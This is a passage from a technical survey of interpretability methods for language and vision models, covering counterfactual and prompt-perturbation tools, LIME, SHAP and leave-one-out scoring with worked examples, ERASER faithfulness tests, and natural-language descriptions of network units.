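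Newer generators tailor their counterfactuals to the model being explained. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) describes a dashboard that looks for possible shortcuts in an NLI model, then prompts a language model for counterfactuals based on them. In *iFlip*, by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), if an edit fails to change the classifier's answer, the generator receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator, editing the hypothesis changed the answer for up to 68% of SNLI pairs, compared with 53% for the best of three earlier methods. On film reviews, nearly every attempt succeeded. Participants in a user study preferred iFlip to two of the earlier methods, but the study had only three participants and ten news articles.

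A changed answer may still be wrong, and people do not always judge this reliably. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), human annotators judged that the label had changed in every SNLI counterfactual they checked, which suggests that inserted keywords had swayed them. If so, the human labels reflect the kind of shortcut that the counterfactuals are meant to expose in models.

### Perturbing the prompt

A general language model can classify texts without task-specific training if a prompt gives it instructions. The prompt usually consists of a template, into which a program inserts each text, and sometimes a few solved examples. Users can therefore perturb the template as well as the input. This matters because wording that people consider equivalent can change accuracy by more than ten percentage points, according to *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt,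 Webson and colleagues, 2022). Their tool, PromptIDE, lets a user list alternatives for up to three parts of a template and tests every combination on up to 20 examples, so three alternatives for each part would give 27 prompts. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) points out that PromptIDE compares prompts without explaining why one works better.

*PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that also suggests changes to the prompt. It can replace a keyword, paraphrase the instruction or add solved examples. In one scenario, a fictional user starts with "What label best describes this news article?", which gets 60% of a test set right. Replacing "label" with "topic" raises this to 70%, and paraphrasing the whole question raises it to 80%. But the test set has only 20 texts, so the total improvement is just four more correct answers. A user who tries many prompts and keeps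 the best will also gain some accuracy by luck, and needs new texts to measure how much of the gain is real.

Ten computer science students with little experience of language models tried both PromptAid and a plain text box, in varying order. They rated PromptAid as less mentally demanding, found it easier to keep track of their changes with it, and were more confident in the prompts they ended up with. All these differences were statistically significant. However, the statistical comparison covered only the students' ratings, not the accuracy of their final prompts, so it doesn't show whether their greater confidence was justified.

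### Separating the prompt's effect from chance

Classification still gives one label per input, but when a model writes a story or gives advice, its output is long and varies between runs because the program draws each token at random. Suppose a user asks for a story about a doctor and gets a woman, then adds the name "Smith" to the prompt and gets a man. The name may have had no effect. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What's the Difference?* that 73% of the doctors were women when the prompt contained no name. If the rest were men, two stories from that prompt would differ in the doctor's gender about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27).

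The remedy is to run each prompt many times and compare the shares. If prompts A and B each produce n stories, and shares p_A and p_B of them have a woman as the doctor, the typical size of a chance difference between the shares is the standard error:

SE = √[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n]

Suppose 7 of 10 stories from prompt A and 5 of 10 from prompt B include a woman. The difference is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.21, so chance could easily explain it. If 200 stories per prompt gave the same shares, the standard error would be 0.05, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Large effects can be detected with fewer runs. Hedderich and colleagues found that "Smith" made 99% of the doctors men, a change that would probably be obvious in ten stories per prompt. Switching off the randomness would leave one story per prompt and hide how often the others differ, so it would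 not replace repeated runs.

This calculation works only if the user already knows what to count. If a user checked 1,000 words for differences, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 would pass even if the two prompts had the same effect. Hedderich and colleagues' tool, Spotlight, searches for words and groups of words that differ systematically between two sets of outputs. The researchers tested several search methods on stories in which they had changed the doctors' pronouns. The method they chose detected a difference between 50% and 80% male doctors with 50 stories per group but not with 10, and it missed a difference between 50% and 60%.

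Hedderich and colleagues also used Spotlight to show that prompt formatting alone can change a model's answers, an effect few users would look for. They asked a model for its view on 500 statements of opinion. It disagreed with about half of them when the prompt used line breaks as separators, and with 92% when the separators were double vertical bars.

Fifty crowd workers then looked for differences between two groups of ten short texts. Without help, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups, and only 25% noticed that farms in Kansas and Kenya grew different crops. In the farm texts, 54% reported differences that were not systematic. More participants found the real differences when they saw the relevant word pattern, especially in the farm texts. These results are good evidence that people confuse sampling noise with the effect of a prompt, but weaker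 evidence for Spotlight as a whole, because participants did not have to pick the correct pattern out of a longer list.

### Tools of 2026

Two tools from 2026 display many outputs at once. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, GROVE, which merges the outputs into a graph. Each output is a path through the graph, and paths join where the outputs use the same or similar words. Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three experiments with crowd workers, each of whom used both displays.

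| Task | Participants analysed | More accurate display | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | 36 of 47 | graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 of 44 | list | 6 points |
| Identify differences between two prompts' outputs | 40 of 40 | list | 10 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. The graph helped people judge the overall variety but made them worse at working out what changing the prompt had done, which is the task closest to explanation. The missing participants had run out of time with one of the displays, so the results of the first two experiments may not hold for slower users.

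*Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) uses heat maps with a column for each output and a row for each topic, style or type of formatting. In one example, the researchers asked a small Llama model a philosophy question 100 times at each of three levels of politeness. The rude prompt often led to refusals, as earlier research had suggested, but so did the neutral one. The researchers demonstrated the method in four scenarios but did not test it with users.

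These tools need only a model's outputs, which are often all that the company running the model makes available. But the outputs can stay the same when something inside the model changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a model gave the same correct answer whether the template contained "Answer" or "ANSWER", but the estimated effects of combinations of input words on that answer changed in size, and some changed from positive to negative. This is a single case, but it suggests that getting the same answer is poor evidence that the model reasoned the same way.

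With open models, users can still intervene inside the network. *InTraVisTo* (2025) describes a graphical interface for editing the vectors between a transformer's layers, much as NLIZE's users edited attention. Users can also edit a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) arranges these steps as a hierarchy of topics that users can change. In a study of the tool, 16 participants were able to spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the answers. This shows that the written steps can influence the answer, but not that they contain everything that determined it.

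*PatchLens* (2026) adapts methods for studying a network's internal computations for use by non-experts. Its evaluation compared 32 people who used PatchLens with 29 who used an older teaching tool, Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens group ran 211 different prompts and wrote 78 from scratch, while the other group ran 27 and wrote one. Some of this gap comes from the tools' design, since PatchLens has a tutorial with 18 prompts, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example and doesn't require users to enter a prompt. The counts show that PatchLens encouraged people to experiment, but running more prompts does not by itself mean that they understood the model better.

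## Scoring words by removing or replacing them

With most interactive tools, a person decides what to change, but a program can do this instead. It removes words from a text, runs the model on what is left, and converts the changes in the output into a score for each word, which produces a highlight. The main methods differ in which words they remove together and how they combine the results.

### Leave-one-out

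The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time. If the model predicts label y for text x, the score of word i is

score(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

A positive score means that the model was more confident with the word than without it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a variant of this score to look for the causes of errors. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, so a negative score means that the word makes the model do worse. In a sentiment classifier, "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" both had strongly negative scores. These words usually signal a bad review, but here they are part of the praise. Li and colleagues also trained a second program to find the smallest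 set of words whose removal changes the answer, because a prediction may depend on several words together.

### Three methods on one negation

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is not bad" positive with probability 0.80. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only "not" and "bad" affect the output. The probabilities below are invented.

| Which of the two words remain | p(positive) |
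|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.80 |
| "not" only | 0.40 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and "bad" a score of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. So "bad" counts as evidence for a positive review, although on its own it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.10.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes several words at once. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, and records the model's output f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a linear model

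g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², in which the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original text. The coefficients wᵢ are the scores. For long texts, LIME first selects a limited number of words, so that the explanation stays short enough to read.

A five-word review has only 32 possible copies, so the fit can use all of them. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives "not" 0.43, "bad" 0.13 and the other words 0, with w₀ = 0.14. This linear model matches the classifier poorly, since it predicts 0.14 when both words are missing and the classifier returns 0.50. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even on texts close to the original, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

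Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of explanation methods on them, called SHAP. If v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, and the text has n words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

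The sum runs over every set S that does not contain word i. This is the same as adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change when word i is added. In half of the orders, "not" is added before "bad" and changes the probability from 0.50 to 0.40. In the other half, it is added after "bad" and changes the probability from 0.10 to 0.80. Its score is the average of −0.10 and 0.70, which is 0.30. For "bad", the changes are −0.40 and 0.40, so its score is 0.

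| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The scores differ because the methods treat the interaction between the two words differently. One equation reproduces the classifier's four outputs exactly:

p(positive) = 0.50 − 0.10·z_not − 0.40·z_bad + 0.80·z_not·z_bad

The last term, which applies only when both words are present, is the largest, but single-word scores can't show it separately. Leave-one-out adds the full 0.80 to each word's score, LIME adds two thirds of it, and the Shapley value adds half. LIME's share depends on how it weights the 32 copies. With equal weights, it would give the Shapley values here, and if only the closest copies counted, it would give the leave-one-out scores.

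Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for an empty one, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Lundberg and Lee showed that they are the only additive scores that have this property, assign zero to absent words, and never lower a word's score when a change to the model increases the word's contribution or leaves it the same. They also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. But these properties don't make the scores informative about negation. "Bad" gets the same score as "film", even though adding or removing "bad" always changes the output and adding or removing "film" never does.

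### Scoring pairs and phrases

The natural correction is to give groups of words their own scores. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) scores pairs of words, and found negation among the large interactions in a sentiment classifier. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) extends the scores to larger groups. In a review that said fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", the word "disappointed" scored negative on its own, but "won't" and "disappointed" scored positive together.

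Scoring groups of words takes a lot of computation, because a text of 20 words has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Exact Shapley values for single words already require the model's output on every subset. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by considering only nearby words. In the paper's example, the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks.", the score of "not" depends mostly on "heartwarming" and "entertaining", so distant words can be ignored. C-Shapley further restricts the subsets to unbroken runs of words, which also avoids fragments such as "It not heartwarming".

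In 2025, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein published a diagnostic framework for comparing highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer spans. In one fact-checking example, the important words include "Rodney", but only a pair can show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence. In 2026, they and their colleagues published a second framework for evaluating highlights of how language models use the context they receive. Sun concludes from the variety of explanations and tests that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

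Single-word scores can still expose a serious fault when the fault involves single words. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. Among the words LIME highlighted were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The highlighted words were enough to show that the classifier would fail on other texts.

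### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Since the methods disagree, researchers need a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two tests in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Both tests treat the highlighted words as a rationale:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | rationale alone)

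High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that removing the rationale removed much of the model's confidence. For sufficiency, confusingly, low is good. A value of zero means that the rationale alone gives the same confidence as the full text, and a negative value means that the model is more confident with the rationale alone. For the invented review, the results are:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
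|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| "not bad" | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.00 |

Most readers would choose "not bad", which has perfect sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness of the three. Removing both words leaves a neutral text, while removing only "not" leaves "bad", which pushes the model towards the opposite label. So comprehensiveness can favour half a phrase over the whole.

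To test a list of scores instead of a fixed rationale, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. These are the averages for e-SNLI:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

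LIME had the best results on both tests for six of the seven datasets. On film reviews, attention scores matched the words that people had marked better than LIME's scores did, but they did worse on both tests, as one would expect of an explanation that is more plausible than faithful. Still, the comparison favours LIME, because both LIME and the tests work by removing words. If the model behaves strangely on incomplete texts, that behaviour will affect both LIME's scores and the test results. DeYoung and colleagues themselves call the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

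### Confident answers to nonsense

Models behave strangely on incomplete texts. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with input reduction, which removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats this for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

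The words left after input reduction were often meaningless. One question-answering model received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction cut the question to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI pair, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". An inference model predicted contradiction with confidence 0.977. It still predicted contradiction, with confidence 0.706, when the hypothesis was cut to "dancing", which the premise plainly supports.

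People's accuracy on SNLI pairs whose correct label was entailment fell from 76% on the originals to 28% on the reduced versions. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with words removed at random, they chose each about equally often on most tasks. The decomposable attention model used in NLIZE, however, gave the same answer as the original model on 81.3% of a sample of reduced SNLI pairs.

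"Did" is an excellent rationale by the sufficiency test, with a score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. The score accurately reflects the model's behavior when the question is just "did", but the model may not have relied on that word when it answered the full question.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since models are not ordinarily trained to have low confidence on nonsense. They also warn that odd results are not always the explanation method's fault. In one example, a model was given a paragraph about where two American football teams practised and asked where the Broncos had practised. "Broncos" scored as the least important word in the question. The model gave the same answer when the word was removed, even though the question no longer showed which team it was about. The low score for "Broncos" therefore reflects a real fault in the model.

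### The unnatural-input objection and its remedies

The usual objection to removing words is that the model's confidence may fall only because texts with missing words are unlike its training data (out-of-distribution).

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this version of the objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, the cause of the fall is clear because only the words changed. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, and a score can depend on other things. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The score then depends on the model's output for the mask token. The model could not have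 learned that output from its training data, so the output depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on settings its designers chose. The score is therefore misleading, even though it is calculated correctly.

One remedy is to change how the model is trained. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average length of a reduced SNLI hypothesis rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. After this training, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which is much more sensible. Hase and colleagues instead added a copy of every training text with most of its words removed and the original label kept. A fragment compatible with several labels will then appear with all of them, so the model can learn to be unsure about it. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets.

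Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, similarly masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of the training examples. They used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal values on masked texts still looked normal. Over 16 datasets, scores based on masking became consistently more faithful. However, the model has to be trained this way, so the method doesn't help with a model that is already in use. An older procedure, ROAR, removes the supposedly important words from the training data and trains a new model. As Madsen and colleagues point out, this takes a lot of computation and tests the explanation on a different model from the one it was meant to explain.

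Another remedy is to replace words instead of deleting them, without changing the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a text generator to write the replacements and finds that the resulting texts resemble the model's usual input. The ranking of explanation methods changed significantly when words were masked or deleted instead. Any claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to come with a description of how the test removed or replaced words.

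How good a method looks also depends on what it is compared with. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same number of model runs and compared them with a random search that tries sets of words and keeps the best one. Only their own search procedure consistently beat random search, while LIME, which won in the ERASER tests, did not. Their procedure searches directly for high test scores, so its success shows that it optimises the tests well but does not remove the tests' weaknesses.

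The problem persists in larger models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) applied SHAP to a Gemma model with two billion weights and argued that SHAP, too, depends on combinations of words the model has probably never encountered. When an edit to the text changed the model's answer, the edited words did not always get the highest scores. Interactions between words could also explain this.

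### What sufficiency measures

In the invented review, "bad" has a sufficiency of 0.70, the worst of the three, because it is scored without the "not" that reverses its meaning. The score therefore reflects the omitted word as much as the chosen one. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using six datasets and four small transformers. They propose calling the measure "contextual impact" because it captures the effect of the words outside the rationale.

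They used rationales marked by people and expected that a low value, supposedly the sign of an informative rationale, would go with correct predictions. They found no such link, and the models tended to be correct more often on the tenth of the texts with the highest values than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap reached 62 and 75 percentage points in versions of BERT and GPT-Neo that had learned to attend to the rationales, but it was 9 points or less for the other two models. Low values also did not mean that a model could easily learn which words belonged to the rationale.

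Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, and the difference can be 0.6 only if that probability is at least 0.6 for the full text. Texts with very high values are therefore almost certain to be predicted correctly. This supports Kamp and colleagues' warning against reading the score as an absolute measure of a rationale's quality. Comparing two rationales for the same prediction is safer, because p(y | x) is then the same for both.

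### Legal experts and court cases

High scores on these tests do not guarantee that an explanation makes sense to the people who need it. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, with an F1 score of 0.77. They extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that scores well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. ISR tries several sources of word scores, including LIME and attention, and for each text keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most.

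Both tests were rescaled so that higher is better. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random scores. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62.

For ten cases in which the court had found a violation, a legal expert then read only the rationales and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were enough to reach it. ISR's rationales were neither supportive nor sufficient in nine cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or ended just before the decisive fact. Another expert had selected passages from the same cases, usually whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. The first expert judged these far more sufficient, although they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's.

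One judge assessed only ten cases, so the exact failure rates are uncertain, but the fragments are bad enough that a second judge would probably agree about most of them. The judge was assessing plausibility, however, and the classifier may still have relied on these fragments. MaRC's high scores are weak evidence that it did, because MaRC optimises the same quantities the tests measure. When Namazov and colleagues applied ROAR instead, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did better than both.

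The snippets also suggest that the classifier may be using the numbering or layout of the documents as a shortcut. In one case, more than half of ISR's 25 snippets contain a paragraph number, as in "the city . 6 . on an". If the classifier does respond to these features, the snippets could be faithful even though they are useless as legal reasons. Removing the paragraph numbers and running the classifier again would test this directly.

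## Sentences built from a network's internal units

A highlight shows where the evidence was in an input but does not name what the model responded to. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) tried to name these features in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*. Their method explains an image classifier that identifies bird species, not a language model. It works out what each internal unit usually responds to and uses this to fill in a sentence, which might begin "This is a Great Grey Shrike because it has white breast, black crown". Later researchers applied the same idea to language models.

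Birds suit the method because similar species differ only in small details. The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heat map over the photograph, but the heat maps for two species can cover much the same part of the bird.

### From filters to a sentence

The units are filters in the last convolutional layer of the network. Each filter f produces a map of where it found a certain pattern in image x, and a pooling step condenses the map into one number, the activation φ(f(x)). To score a species c, the network multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results (along with a constant, left out here):

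score(c) = Σ_f w_cf · φ(f(x))

The names come from captions. People had written five captions for each photograph in the dataset, and a program extracted 9,649 different phrases from them, each an adjective with a noun, such as "red crown". Guo and colleagues call these phrases attributes. They link attribute t to filter f by

p(t | f) ∝ p(t) × Σ φ(f(x))

where the sum runs over the images whose captions contain t. An attribute gets a high value if the filter responds strongly to the images that have it. The factor p(t) favours informative phrases, so "orange beak" counts for more than "small bird", which turns up in many more captions.

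To explain one prediction, the method weights each filter by its contribution to the score of the species:

p(t | x, c) ∝ Σ_f p(t | f) × w_cf · φ(f(x))

The five attributes with the highest values go into the template "This is a ... because it has ...". Guo and colleagues preferred a template to a second network that writes sentences, because that network would add its own uncertainty.

Suppose a network has only two filters, A and B, and the captions contain only three attributes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

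| | red crown | white breast | long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Summed activation of A | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Summed activation of B | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Link to A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Link to B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For filter A, multiplying the first two rows gives 6, 2 and 2, which rescale to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The network then receives a new photograph. A has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 for Chipping Sparrow, so it contributes 1.2 to the score. B has a higher activation, 4, but a weight of only 0.1, so it contributes 0.4. A therefore supplies three quarters of the score and B one quarter, so "red crown" gets 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475. "White breast" gets 0.275 and "long tail" 0.25. If the sentence had room for two attributes, it would be "This is a Chipping Sparrow because it has red crown and white breast."

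The same photograph gives a different sentence for a different species. If the weights for Tree Sparrow are 0.1 for A and 0.225 for B, the contributions are 0.3 and 0.9, and the attributes get 0.225, 0.425 and 0.35. "White breast" and "long tail" now come first. The total score is 1.2, compared with 1.6 for Chipping Sparrow, so a user who compares the two sentences might conclude that the red crown determined the prediction.

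One filter can respond to several patterns, and Guo and colleagues expect other filters to show which one is present. In their example, one filter responds to both "blue head" and "black head", and another only to "blue head". If both filters are active, "blue head" scores higher. They also say that "black head" is more likely if only the first is active, but their formula leaves the two attributes tied in that case, because an inactive filter adds nothing to the sum.

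*Semantic Network Interpretation* (Guo and Farrell, 2022) is a later version that keeps the same core method but changes the evaluation. Its final formulas have product signs where the earlier ones have sums. This is probably a misprint, because the text still describes images without an attribute as contributing nothing, and in a product a single such image would make the whole result zero.

### What the checks measured

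Guo and colleagues checked the links between filters and attributes by using them to find body parts. For an attribute such as "red crown", they combined the filters' maps, weighted by p(t | f), and took the brightest point. They counted this point as correct if its distance from the position people had marked for that body part was within a set fraction of the object's size.

| Weights on the maps | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.3 |
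|---|---|---|---|
| Learned links | 12.2% | 38.7% | 60.9% |
| The same links for every attribute | 8.5% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
| Random location | 3.1% | 12.6% | 28.3% |

The middle row is the important comparison because it uses the same filters without any information about which attribute belongs to which filter. The learned links are more accurate than this baseline at every distance, so they carry information. At the strictest distance the gain is 3.7 percentage points, but nearly nine out of ten points are still in the wrong place.

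The other main check compared the sentences with the human captions using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share. Sentences for correct predictions scored 0.415 and those for wrong predictions scored 0.381. Guo and colleagues took this to suggest that explanations of correct predictions are more accurate. But the captions describe what people saw in the photograph. If the network mistook a sparrow for a blue bird, a faithful explanation should mention blue, which would lower its BLEU score.

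The later version replaces both checks with ratings by crowd workers. The workers judged 80.1% of the filters' top five attributes to be accurate for the image regions that activated each filter most. Accuracy fell from 93.9% for the first attribute to 53.2% for the fifth, so the last attribute in a five-part sentence tends to be the least accurate. For explanations of predictions, average accuracy was 75.8%, and it differed little between correct (76.3%) and wrong (73.8%) predictions. When the workers compared the sentences with heat maps, 41.5% found the sentences more helpful.

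### Correlated with a filter, or used by the network

The weights on the filters are close to faithful by construction, because the network computes the species score as a sum of filter contributions. The filters' names are less reliable. A filter is named "red crown" because it is active on photographs whose captions mention a red crown, but it could be responding to something else in those photographs.

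Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method credits every attribute of an image equally for a filter's activation, even when the filter's map covers only the head. They rely on other images in the dataset to separate the attributes, since a filter for heads should also respond to birds with the same head and different wings. This is risky with bird species, because if those with a red crown nearly always have a black stripe through the eye, a filter for the stripe will get a high value for "red crown". If captions never mention the stripe, or the branch the bird sits on, neither can appear in any explanation.

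Common attributes also have an advantage, because the formula adds up activations instead of averaging them. If a filter responds equally strongly to two attributes, one present in 600 of 6,000 images and the other in 60, the sum for the first is ten times as large. The factor p(t) includes log(6,000/n), where n is the number of images with the attribute, and this is twice as large for the rarer one. The common attribute therefore still ends up with five times the value. This may partly explain why Guo and Farrell found "black crown", the most frequent attribute in the captions, among the leading attributes of 179 filters, more than any other attribute.

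Finding the crown in a photograph, matching the captions and satisfying crowd workers all show that a name fits the images that activate a filter, but none of these checks tests whether the network uses the named feature to make its prediction. To test whether the network used the red crown, someone would have to recolour the crown, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the filter's activation and the species score fall.

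Guo and Farrell deleted one filter at a time from the network without retraining it. This usually changed the number of correct predictions by five or fewer. The filters with the narrowest range of attributes mattered least, and Guo and Farrell suggest that other filters duplicate them. The test measures how much the network's predictions depend on a filter, but not whether the filter's name is accurate.

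The best evidence that the sentences reflect the network comes from cases where its answer differed from the dataset's label. In one case, the network labeled a poor photograph of a Seaside Sparrow as a Blue Grosbeak, and the explanation mentioned a blue head, which Seaside Sparrows do not have. A program trained to write captions would have less reason to mention it. In another, the network answered Yellow Warbler where the dataset had Yellow-bellied Flycatcher, and the explanation listed a yellow crown and head. A bird expert agreed with the network. About 4% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so explanations that help find such errors are useful even if some of the names are imprecise.

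The most common type of error is harder to interpret. The network mistook a Tree Sparrow for a Chipping Sparrow, and the two explanations differed in only one phrase, which was "long tail" in one and "black throat" in the other. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network wrongly treated a long tail as a distinguishing feature. This is reasonable, but a filter that detects something that merely accompanies long tails would have produced the same sentence.

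### SASC: summarise, then test on new text

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to text and adds a test of each description. Its method, SASC ("summarize and score"), explains modules, which the paper defines as functions that take a text and return a number. A module could be a neuron in a language model, or a model that predicts how a small region of the brain responds to language. SASC needs only the module's inputs and outputs.

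SASC first runs the module on every three-word phrase in a collection of texts. It draws 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest outputs and has a language model, GPT-3 in the main experiments, summarise what they have in common. This yields five candidate descriptions. For each one, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that do not, and SASC runs the module on all of them. The score is

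score = [mean f(fitting sentences) − mean f(other sentences)] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's outputs on the original collection. If the fitting sentences average 5, the others 2, and σ is 1.5, the score is 2. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

This is a better test than any that Guo and colleagues ran on their filters' names. If a module responds to some other property of the original phrases, new sentences written from the wrong description will often lack that property, and the score will be low.

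Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 modules they had built so that the correct descriptions were known. Each module returned high values for texts close in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "related to math". SASC found the right description for 88% of the modules, compared with 75% without the scoring step. Its success rate fell to 67% when the phrases came from an unrelated collection of texts, and to 68% with heavy noise added to the outputs. Some wrong descriptions were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", while others were too broad, such as "language" for "ungrammatical".

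They then explained components of BERT, an early transformer, for which the correct descriptions are not known. SASC's descriptions scored higher than human ones 61% of the time, averaging 1.6 against 1.0. The comparison favours SASC, because it chose its descriptions to maximise this score and the people did not. A high score also shows only that texts fitting the description activate the module, not that the description covers everything that activates it. If a module responds to every sport, for example, sentences about tennis will activate it as strongly as sentences about sport in general, so "tennis" can score as high as "sport".

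Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only what produces a module's strongest responses, and that it assumes a short phrase can describe the module at all. To check whether the descriptions relate to how the components are used, they trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the BERT components and read the descriptions of the 25 components with the largest weights. For classifying news by topic, 96% of these descriptions were relevant to the task, but for classifying emotions in tweets only 35% were. Both results concern new classifiers built on top of BERT, so they do not show how BERT itself uses the components.

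### Language models that describe neurons and activations

In a transformer, the block of weights that transforms each vector separately contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the vector at the current position. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a description. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. The score measured how well the predictions followed the real values. A description that is too narrow should score lower, because GPT-4 would fail to predict some of the activations from it.

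Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested these descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether it affected the model's output in the way the description implied. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and intervening on their neurons had little or no such effect. The error rates count directly against the descriptions, but the weak causal effects are harder to interpret because other neurons may perform the same function, as sometimes happens with attention heads.

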